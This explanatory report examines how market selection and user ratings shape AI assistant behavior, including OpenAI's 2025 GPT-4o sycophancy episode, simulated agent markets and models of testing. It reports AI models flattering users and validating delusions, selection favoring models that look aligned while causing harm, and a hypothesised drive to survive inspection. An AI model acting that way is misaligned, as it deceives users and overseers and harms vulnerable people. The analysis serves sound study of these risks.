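# How Markets and Users Select Which AI Behaviors Spread

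## How AI products are made, measured, kept and withdrawn

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Gemini, from Google. Their makers revise them constantly. They train several versions and release one, imitate features that work for a rival, and drop products that few people use or that cause trouble. Selection among products is the process by which some AI versions, products or characters spread while others lose users or disappear. Customers, courts and the public take part in it, mostly without meaning to, and over a few years it can change the behavior people encounter when they talk to an AI.

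### From text prediction to release

An assistant is built on a language model, a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Training starts with an enormous body of writing. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the numbers in small steps, each making the correct continuation slightly more probable. After a great many steps, the model can continue a legal brief, a recipe or a quarrel between neighbors. It is not yet an assistant, because it may follow a question with five more in the style of an exam paper instead of answering it.

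Post-training shapes how the model responds. For the original ChatGPT, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same question from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model, called a reward model, which scores new answers. The score is a reward signal, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can combine several signals, such as rewarding code that passes its tests and answers of the kind that users tend to like. The same text predictor can become a blunt assistant or an ingratiating one, depending on the mix of signals.

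Some behavior comes from neither stage. The company usually starts each conversation with standing instructions, called the system prompt, which might tell the model to keep answers short or to go by a certain name. Rewriting them takes minutes and doesn't change the model's numbers. A business that rents a model can write its own system prompt, so the same model may answer questions at a bank's help desk and play a pirate in a children's game. The character a model presents in conversation is called its persona, whether it comes from training, instructions or the user.

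A developer often trains several candidate versions and picks one to release. It may then offer the product to only part of the public. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, an always-on agent (a program that carries out tasks of many steps for a user), only for subscribers to its Pro plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports two reasons given by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman: the feature needs a great deal of computing power, and a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. In December the company extended Dots to its Plus plan, which it said gains in efficiency had made possible.

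Most AI assistants run on their makers' computers, so a company can replace the model for every user within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. Open-weight models are harder to withdraw because anyone can download them, and copies on other people's machines keep working even if the developer stops offering the model.

### What can survive and spread

Selection can act on a candidate version, a released model, a persona, an app or a company's whole way of building AI products, and survival means something different for each.

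A candidate version survives when the company releases it, while the others stay in storage. A version spreads when the company starts the next round of training from it or trains a smaller model on its answers. Once a model is on the market, it survives as long as customers keep sending it requests and the company keeps paying to run it. As demand rises, the company runs identical copies of the model on more servers. The model also spreads indirectly when other developers train on its output or build variants of it.

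Personas are much easier to copy, because a persona may consist of only a page of instructions. A persona lasts as long as people talk to it and the host keeps it available, and it spreads when other users borrow or rewrite its text. When OpenAI opened a store for customized versions of ChatGPT in January 2024, users had already made more than three million.

An app gives a model an interface, a price, a memory and a set of tools. It survives by keeping its users, and it spreads when competitors imitate its features. An app and the model inside it can end at different times. ChatGPT has kept its name since November 2022, while OpenAI has replaced the models behind it many times. OpenAI also launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025 and discontinued it in August 2026, while ChatGPT continued.

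A company's way of building is the least visible of these. It includes which data the staff collect, whom they hire to rate answers, and which test results can stop a release. These practices last as long as the company can fund them and still believes in them. They spread through published papers, employees who change jobs, and imitation. Training on human rankings of answers spread in these ways and became standard across the industry.

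### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, in terms general enough to cover genes, organisms or whole populations. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), descendants must resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants must leave more descendants than others because of how they differ (differential propagation). None of these conditions requires DNA, and where all three hold, the makeup of the population tends to shift toward the variants that propagate best.

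A company that wants a successor to its popular model might train six candidate versions with different data and different blends of reward signals. This produces variation. One version may be terse, another may ask the user many questions, and another may be warm and chatty. There is also heredity, because all six reuse much of the current model's training material and have to pass many of the same tests, so they resemble the current model more than they resemble a rival's. Differential propagation occurs when the company releases one version and not the others. If trial users come back most often to the warm version and the company releases it, that version will answer hundreds of millions of people and serve as the template for next year's candidates, passing on its traits in the same way, while the other five will answer nobody.

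If a company picks the warm version of an AI product, and that version also agrees more readily with mistaken users, that readiness spreads along with the warmth, although nobody chose it. A trait that changes because it is linked to another trait under selection is called a correlated trait.

The conditions can also hold across a whole market, without any retraining. For example, one assistant might give in to mistaken users 10 percent of the time and another 20 percent. If the first has 70 percent of all conversations and the second has 30 percent, the average rate across the market is 13 percent. If each comes to have half of the conversations, the average rises to 15 percent, though neither assistant has changed.

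The analogy with biology is loose because people partly decide what AI products inherit. Between generations, developers can remove a trait or copy one from a competitor's product that shares no ancestry with their own. Selection among products also differs from gradient descent because it acts on finished models rather than adjusting the numbers inside one.

### What companies measure

A company needs measurements to choose among versions of a product. Engagement is how much people use the product, measured in time, messages or visits. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, week or month. If 1,000 people first open an app on a Monday and 400 open it again the next Monday, one-week retention is 40 percent. An in-the-moment rating is a judgment a user gives during or just after a conversation, such as a thumbs-up beneath an answer.

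Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a new version changes any of these numbers. They might give the new version to a randomly chosen 2 percent of users and the old one to another 2 percent, then compare how the groups react. Because the company assigns users at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version rather than from the sort of person who seeks out new features.

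Each of these numbers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants. Retention probably tracks usefulness fairly well for a tool that formats spreadsheets, but less well for a product that people might return to out of habit or loneliness. Often the proxy ought to track long-term benefit, meaning the effect of using an AI on a person's knowledge, decisions, relationships and aims over weeks or longer, as that person would judge it on reflection. A student who practices algebra with a chatbot all spring has benefited if she can solve the equations alone in June, even though in March she might have given more thumbs-ups to a chatbot that did her homework.

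Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or the users' interests warrant. For example, an assistant might call a business plan brilliant when the shop it describes would lose money on every sale, or retract a correct sum because the user asks "are you sure?" An assistant can be gentle about the shop plan without being sycophantic if it still points out the losses.

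A human-friendly disposition is a stable tendency to be honest with people, serve their long-term benefit and remain under their control, which takes more than avoiding flattery. Whether or not anyone was checking, an assistant with this disposition would tell the owner about the losses, help look for a workable price, and stop if told to, even halfway through placing the orders.

### The scale of use in late 2026

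OpenAI announced at the end of July that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By early December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one in twelve weekly users (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). The subscriber total includes business plans, which OpenAI had left out of its February figure of 50 million, so the number of paying users has not necessarily doubled. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in October that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

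AI companies count their users differently. OpenAI reports weekly ChatGPT users, a stricter standard than the monthly users its competitors report. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the companies' own figures with estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which uses the same method for every app.

| Assistant | Seller | Seller's own latest count | Sensor Tower estimate, May 2026 |
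|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 1.2 billion a week | 1.1 billion a month |
| Gemini | Google | over 1 billion a month (October 2026) | 662 million a month |
| Meta AI | Meta | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | no figure given |
| Claude | Anthropic | none published | 245 million a month |
| Grok | xAI | 117 million a month (March 2026) | no figure given |

The measurement method makes a large difference for Gemini. Google was claiming 900 million monthly users in the same month that Sensor Tower estimated 662 million.

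Chatbots' market shares have changed quickly. ChatGPT's share of use among chatbot apps fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent, according to Apptopia data published by Fortune (2026). Rijo notes that another firm, Comscore, counted the messages Americans sent to seven assistants and found that ChatGPT's share fell from 70 percent in January 2026 to 50 percent in June, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the two firms measured different things and found the same shift. ChatGPT's total audience still grew throughout 2026. Selection depends on relative growth, so a product can lose ground even while gaining hundreds of millions of users.

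Businesses are a second group of customers. OpenAI says it has more than two million business customers. Google's direct customers for its models, including companies that build them into their own software, now send and receive nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, more than four times as many as a year ago. Google's cloud division, which rents out computing power and AI models, doubled its quarterly revenue to $30.7 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes the rise to business demand for AI.

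### Choice, supply and benefit

What users choose, what companies supply and what is good for users are separate questions that call for different evidence. The fact that a product has a billion users does not show that all of them approve of it, and their approval does not prove that it benefits them.

Total user counts are poor evidence of which AI products people choose, because they don't show whether users picked a product over alternatives. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users 20 months after its launch, while ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users. The News in Data points out that Meta had put its assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, which billions of people already used. That placement may account for a good part of Meta AI's count.

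The supply of AI models also depends on factors other than users' preferences, including cost, law and the convictions of the people in charge. On October 9, 2026, Google removed the Flash and Pro models from free Gemini accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite. Free users' preferences did not cause this change, and Google gave no reason for it in its help pages.

Whether a product is good for its users is the hardest of these to judge from company data. OpenAI said in July that six months after signing up, people send about 50 percent more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of task, according to a Norwegian report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere*. The wider range of tasks suggests that people keep finding new uses for it. But if the average covers only people who stayed for six months, it leaves out everyone who tried the product and gave up.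 Message counts also don't distinguish a person who is learning to run a business from one who is putting off a hard conversation at home.

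## How selection among products differs from training by gradient descent

Gradient descent and selection among products can each make the typical AI terser or more agreeable, so average behavior across the market doesn't show which one caused the change. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) treats them as nested loops, with gradient updates in the inner loop and competitors replacing poorly performing deployed models in the outer loop.

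### One step of training, one month of a market

Engineers begin with an objective, usually a loss, L, that is high when the model's answers are poor. For each parameter (a number that training can adjust), the procedure works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss. These slopes together form the gradient, ∇L, and the procedure moves all the parameters a short way downhill at once:

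θ′ = θ − η∇L

Here θ stands for the current parameters, θ′ for the new ones and η for the step size. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) points out that the steps are large while the model is far from its best and shrink as it gets closer.

For selection, let pᵢ be product i's share of all users and wᵢ its monthly retention. W is the average retention across the market, counting each product in proportion to its share. A month later the product's share is:

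pᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ / W

A product gains share if it keeps more of its users than the average product does. The formula has no term for what is inside the product.

Suppose assistants A, B and C start with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the users and keep 90, 95 and 99 percent of them each month. Average retention is 93.3 percent, so A's share falls only to 48.2 percent after one month. C overtakes A in the tenth month. After a year, A has kept 28 percent of its original users, B 54 percent and C 89 percent, so their shares of the remaining users are about 29, 34 and 37 percent. Average retention has risen to 95 percent, though no model has changed.

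The example leaves out new users. An assistant that loses a tenth of its users every month can still grow if advertising brings in more than that, so in a real market w would have to include new users too.

Real products do change while their shares are shifting. Evolutionary biologists have a formula for separating the two effects, the Price equation, and Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies it to machine learning too. For the market average of any trait z:

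change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here w is a product's retention divided by the market average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the effect of shifting shares. It is positive if products with more of the trait keep more of their users. E(wΔz) is the effect of changes in the products themselves, weighted by their new shares.

Suppose A ends 20 percent of its answers with a question inviting the user to continue, B 40 percent and C 60 percent. The market average starts at 34 percent and reaches 41.5 percent after the year, purely because users have left at different rates. If C's maker then retrains it to ask only 40 percent of the time, the average drops to 34.1 percent. Surveys at the start and the end would show almost no change, although selection had raised the average by 7.5 points and training had lowered it by 7.4.

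Frank shows that gradient descent and natural selection are versions of one mathematical law. Each multiplies a push toward better performance by a "metric," which determines how far the push moves the model or population in each direction. In plain gradient descent the metric is the same in all directions, so training can produce a model unlike any that exists. In natural selection the metric is the variation already present in the population. If every assistant on the market flattered its users equally, people who hated flattery could not switch to a less flattering one, so selection could not reduce it. Strong selection also uses up variation as the most successful products take over, and it then stalls until someone builds something different.

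*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* counts gradient descent as a form of selection on parameters, but acknowledges that the gradient biases the variation instead of leaving it to chance. This makes a large practical difference, because an engineer can use the gradient to decide how to change the parameters before changing them, while customers can only choose among finished products.

### Speed, criteria and bundles

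Training by gradient descent is much faster than selection among finished models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a post-training run at Meta that took roughly 10,000 steps in one or two days on 256 chips. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta went through 15 versions, or about one a month, of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

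A whole market can change even more slowly, because the speed depends on the ratio between two products' retention rates. In the example, C gains 10 percent on A every month. If two assistants kept 99 and 98 percent of their users each month, the better one would need more than five and a half years to double its share relative to the other. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model of competing AI types. In that model, when conditions stop favoring the alignment that human control had established, the mix of types takes time to change, so behavior soon afterward may differ considerably from what selection will eventually sustain. Well-behaved products on sale today are therefore weak evidence that today's market rewards good behavior.

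Identifiable people write the training objective, even if they write it badly, but nobody writes an objective for a market. Frank notes that a learning algorithm starts from a known rule and calculates the result, whereas biologists usually see the result and have to infer the rule. Analysts of AI products also have to infer the rule. They can see that C retained 99 percent of its users, but they can't tell from that number whether users stayed because C was accurate, because it flattered them or because they couldn't work out how to cancel.

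Selection among products responds to a wider range of qualities than training does. Training responds only to what engineers have managed to score, while users can leave over anything, including a slow reply or a price rise. But each cancellation carries very little information about what to change in the product, whereas one training step gives a separate correction to every parameter. Han and colleagues found that retention is also hard to use in training, because it comes so long after any particular answer that models predict it poorly. Both processes can miss harm to people other than the user.

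Engineers can also train one habit specifically, for instance by adding conversations in which the assistant sticks to a correct sum when a user disputes it. This can change other habits too, because the same parameters produce many behaviors. Users have less control because they can only keep or drop the whole assistant. They can't subscribe to its patience without its flattery, so correlated traits spread together.

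### A market of twenty agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market small enough to observe this process. Its 20 agents all ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, which consisted of two multiplications of five-digit numbers and a subtraction. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

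In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer and paid nothing for tokens. In the other, they paid one unit for each token they wrote and nothing for mistakes. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace each one, the researchers picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation." In a neutral condition without money, they removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents at random too, which kept variation and heredity but took away selection. They ran each condition ten times.

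The table gives the averages that Pilgrim and colleagues report. A founding lineage consists of one of the original 20 agents and its descendants.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
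| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The two markets were about equally harsh at first. The average agent lost around 215 units a round under fines and 209 under token charges, enough to bankrupt it by the fifth round in either market. To break even, an agent had to get 80 percent of its answers right under fines or write no more than 100 tokens under token charges. Agents charged for tokens still averaged 160 in the last round, so selection was probably incomplete. Even so, in eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

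The surviving prompts are in plain English, so the result is easy to inspect. Where errors cost money, agents had inherited instructions such as "Double-check your calculations." Where tokens cost money, one prompt read "You are a silent calculator" and another "Do not write a single word."

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though no payment rule was based on it. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Language models do long arithmetic better when they write out the intermediate steps, which uses more tokens. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it came from the model and not from the market. A rule that bankrupts the agents that use many tokens therefore bankrupts most of the accurate ones. In the terms of the Price equation, accuracy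 fell because it had a negative covariance with survival.

The agents could not have planned any of this, because they had no feedback or memory and nobody told them how the market paid. Claude also rewrote the prompts without knowing which market they were for.

In the neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent without any selection. With only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that Claude tended to make the prompts more careful whenever it rewrote them. Some of the improvement under fines probably came from this drift, so the fairer measure of selection's effect is the gap between 94 percent under fines and 67 percent without selection, which was significant. The rise in token use under fines was not distinguishable from the drift. Under token charges, selection lowered accuracy to 10 percent despite the upward drift.

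The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and Pilgrim and colleagues tuned some settings in a pilot. They did not test a market that prices both accuracy and tokens, as most real buyers do to some degree. A customer who checked the sums would soon drop a service that got nine in ten of them wrong, so the result matters most for work that buyers can't or don't check. In the token market, the replacements tracked reality less faithfully than the models they replaced, which counts against the optimistic assumption in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* that competition replaces models with more faithful rivals.

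Training by gradient descent, like selection among products, can also change traits correlated with the one it favors. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on audience approval also increased harmful behavior. Engineers who notice such a side effect in training can add something to the objective to counteract it, but no one is in charge of a market's objective.

### Where the two processes join

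User reactions can enter training directly. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a separate model to predict when users would attach a heart emoji to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot, and used its predictions as a reward signal alongside signals for helpfulness and safety. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week. OpenAI likewise used thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

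Meta then ran an A/B test. A version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7 percent more of them than the baseline, and one with a larger weight received 28 percent more. Both versions became bubblier in tone and scored lower than the baseline on helpfulness and safety. With too much weight on hearts, the model learned to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

Developers can also use the same predictor to select among finished models. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained for hearts, the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried the models. Han and colleagues propose using it, alongside other checks, to block the release of any model likely to get fewer hearts. Developers would then use one measure of user affection both to train a model by gradient descent and to help choose which finished models to release.

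Nie and colleagues describe the full cycle for Meta's chat characters. The team wanted to increase engagement, which has no gradient because no formula connects a model's parameters to the number of days on which someone opens Instagram to talk to a character. So the team trained reward models to predict which answers people would find engaging, and used those predictions to guide training. For part of the training data, a model wrote several answers to a user's message, the reward model scored them, and the best one went into the training set if it scored high enough. Gradient descent then trained the next model to imitate the selected answers.

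The team tested candidate versions and put the best into a seven-day A/B test, typically with a tenth of traffic on the new model and a tenth on the old. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement. Version 12 was the exception. On messages from real users, the reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, far more often than usual, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. Training had produced answers that scored well on the reward model but engaged users less, and the A/B test exposed this because it measured how actual users responded. The team has since treated any rate above 65 percent as a warning.

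The team also used conversations with each deployed version to build the next version's training data. Training starts from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 model, so much of one version's influence on the next comes through data. The users a version attracts, and the moods it brings out in them, therefore affect what the next version learns.

Imitation by rivals also links selection and training. If B's maker notices that C is gaining users and copies C's habit of closing with a question, the market average in the earlier example rises from 41.5 to about 48 percent even if no users switch products. B's maker may also have copied the wrong trait, since C's users might have stayed for its accuracy rather than its questions.

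### When tests reward looking aligned

Companies also select models with safety tests, which measure whether a model appears aligned, meaning that it behaves as its evaluators think it should. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates what happens over many generations if appearance differs from reality. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs," and each belief has two numbers, one for how good it looks on the test and one for how much good it actually does. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good but does harm, regardless of intent.

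If how good a belief looks is unrelated to how good it is, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start. Selection raised that share to about 35 percent on average, because it removed beliefs that looked bad and left harmful ones that looked good. With a perfect test, deceptive beliefs vanished. Stricter selection barely changed the final share and mostly made the population settle sooner, so a company may gain very little by raising the pass mark on a flawed test.

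In a second setup, Eicher drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. Only a tenth came from the deceptive cluster, but 32 percent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of selection, because the neutral cluster lies close to the boundary and probably also supplied some beliefs that were harmful but looked good.

Eicher then tested remedies. Gradually making the evaluators better at telling good from harmful cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell, which a company would see as its models getting worse. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs, on its own, reduced the real good that the models did. Combining both remedies in a population where mutation kept introducing new beliefs cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points, increased the real good, and left test scores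 about the same. Eicher did not test these three changes in pairs, so it isn't clear which of them the success depended on. The experiments used no language models, and the results don't measure how common such traits are in real ones. They do show that a population can become more deceptive under testing even if no model is trying to pass.

### Does selection act on whole systems?

Some writers doubt that this kind of selection has much to do with AI. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Eric Drexler (2025) argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures." Animals that die before reproducing leave no descendants, so evolution built self-preservation into everything animals do, but a model's training objective does not include the model's own persistence. Drexler adds that even a poor intermediate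 state in training provides information about how to improve the model, and that AI developers can borrow one another's inventions, whereas bats cannot acquire the wings of birds.

This is right about gradient descent, but it leaves out the market, which also helps decide which AI systems exist. Drexler includes the market later in his essay. Both the original and *The Resource Frame*, the version he renamed and revised in January 2026, describe companies deploying systems according to how well they serve people, which he compares to the breeding of domestic animals. Deployment is a decision about a whole system. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes Drexler's sentence with approval in *What Does AI Want?*, yet his earlier essay *The Selfish Machine* accepts that the market weeds out unsuccessful AIs and preserves the best.

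Drexler's main conclusion, that a drive to survive doesn't arise by default, can still hold. The agents in Pilgrim's market went bankrupt as whole systems, and their traits changed a great deal, but none of them needed to care about bankruptcy.

Boudry writes that a deployed model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone, so apparent deception serves no interest of the model's. He may well be right about the interest, but the claim about spread is too strong. If people stay longer with an assistant that hides its mistakes, its market share grows, and its conversations may be used to train its successor. Misleading answers then become more common, even if they serve no interest of the model's.

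Selection could also act on an AI's motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a pattern of computation inside an AI gains influence if the behavior it causes leads developers or training to keep it. An AI that pursued reward by any means might do well in training but fail an inspection before release. An AI that wanted to be deployed, for whatever purpose, would have a reason to pass both. Inspection could therefore favor something close to a survival motive where inspectors can't tell it from good character. The argument is theoretical, and the essay acknowledges that habits from early training may matter more and that advanced AI may develop in ways its model doesn't capture.

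Drexler allows for such cases in a note that lists ways self-preserving behavior could arise, including reinforcement learning and commercial pressure. He regards these cases as avoidable results of particular design choices. In both versions of the essay, he worries more about selection for pleasing people, which could produce systems that are very good at giving users what they seem to want while eroding their judgment.

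## How user ratings and return rates decided a ChatGPT release

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people excessively. Before most users had tried the update, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users had helped train it, and OpenAI had decided to release it because of how people behaved in an A/B test. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's own account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews by The New York Times with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

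### A reward for being liked

OpenAI began training GPT-4o on users' preferences before launching it in May 2024. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side and recorded which they preferred. People who worked on the model describe the results in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. Early versions trained heavily on these choices were barely better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. The number of people using ChatGPT each day also rose sharply. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

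The April update added another reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These data are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may give one for a correct answer or for a compliment.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total and user approval for the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for only 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

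OpenAI was cautious about the cause, noting that the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was blunter internally, finding that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account includes an estimate of how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

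### How HH won

Engineers made many candidate versions for the April release, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and gave those to some users in an A/B test. A version that staff came to call HH clearly won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, and that researchers asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

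HH did worse in what OpenAI called a "vibe check," in which Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried each candidate by hand. The team thought HH prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, good numbers from users outweighed it.

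OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, though its published rules for the model already discouraged the behavior and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The testers therefore had only an impression to weigh against several favorable measurements.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can help explain why the candidate model HH was flattering, but not why OpenAI chose it over the others. If OpenAI had rejected HH, the same training would still have produced a sycophantic model, but almost nobody would have used it.

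### The arithmetic of choosing among candidates

If flattery is a correlated trait, simple arithmetic gives the amount a company can expect to pick up by choosing the candidate with the best retention. Suppose a company has n candidates whose retention and flattery follow normal distributions (bell curves), with a correlation of ρ between the two. Measure both traits in standard deviations from the average candidate. A candidate's expected flattery is then ρ times its retention, so for the candidate with the best retention:

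expected flattery = ρ × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.16 for five candidates. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner is expected to be 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate.

| Number of candidates | Winner's expected retention, m(n) | Winner's expected flattery if ρ = 0.5 |
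|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Five candidates is a guess at what the Times meant by a handful, and the correlation is only an illustration. Under these assumptions, the winner would be more flattering than average about 73 percent of the time, so a single choice might do no harm. Repeated choices make a rise in flattery more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If a company chose five updates in a row this way, and each new batch of candidates centered on the last winner and varied as much as before, expected flattery would rise by 2.9 standard deviations.

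Training adds to this by shifting all the candidates. If a new reward signal made all five one standard deviation more flattering, the expected winner would be 1.58 standard deviations above the old average, with 1 from training and 0.58 from choosing among them.

A company that measures flattery can correct for it. If flattery and retention have a correlation of 0.5, the company could subtract half of each candidate's flattery score from its retention score and release the candidate with the highest result. That candidate's expected flattery would be average, and its expected retention would fall only from 1.16 to 1.01. The correction would sacrifice more retention if people return mainly for the flattery. At a correlation of 0.9, the company would have to subtract nine-tenths of the flattery score, and more than half of the retention gain would disappear. OpenAI couldn't have made this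 correction in its April 2025 release process because it had no flattery score.

### A rollback to another sycophantic version

Complaints began as soon as HH reached everyone. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

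People in the A/B test liked HH, but the public then ridiculed it. An A/B test averages the reactions of many people, most of whom never post about a chatbot, while the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Neither account mentions a fall in return visits, so the typical user may have kept liking HH. OpenAI withdrew the model because of public embarrassment, even though the company's own measurements had favored it.

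The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. The company still did not go back further, because GG was better than its predecessors at math, science and coding.

ChatGPT kept validating some users' delusions through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with it. Nine went to the hospital and three died, and some families have sued. We can't tell from this count how many of the crises would have happened anyway. In the spring, OpenAI declared an internal "code orange" over sycophancy and put more staff and money into the problem.

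### GPT-5 and the growth target

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to push back on delusions. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5 in targeted tests. In OpenAI's early measurements of real use, they fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

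Many users were angry at losing GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said the model had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Within days Altman promised to bring it back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users. Users also had reasons to protest besides a liking for flattery. OpenAI had removed several models at once without warning, which broke some people's working routines, and others suspected that the company was sending their questions to cheaper models.

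OpenAI continued to make GPT-5 safer, releasing an update on October 3 that it had developed with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update cut responses that fell short of the company's standards in mental health conversations by 65 to 80 percent. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange," this time about growth. He told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

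On December 1 Altman declared a "code red." Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a surge of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including agents and advertising. Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena in November, and Fortune reports that the Gemini app grew from 650 million to 750 million monthly users in one quarter. According to the Journal report that Low reprints, Altman asked in his memo for "better use of user signals" to put OpenAI at the top of rankings like LM Arena.

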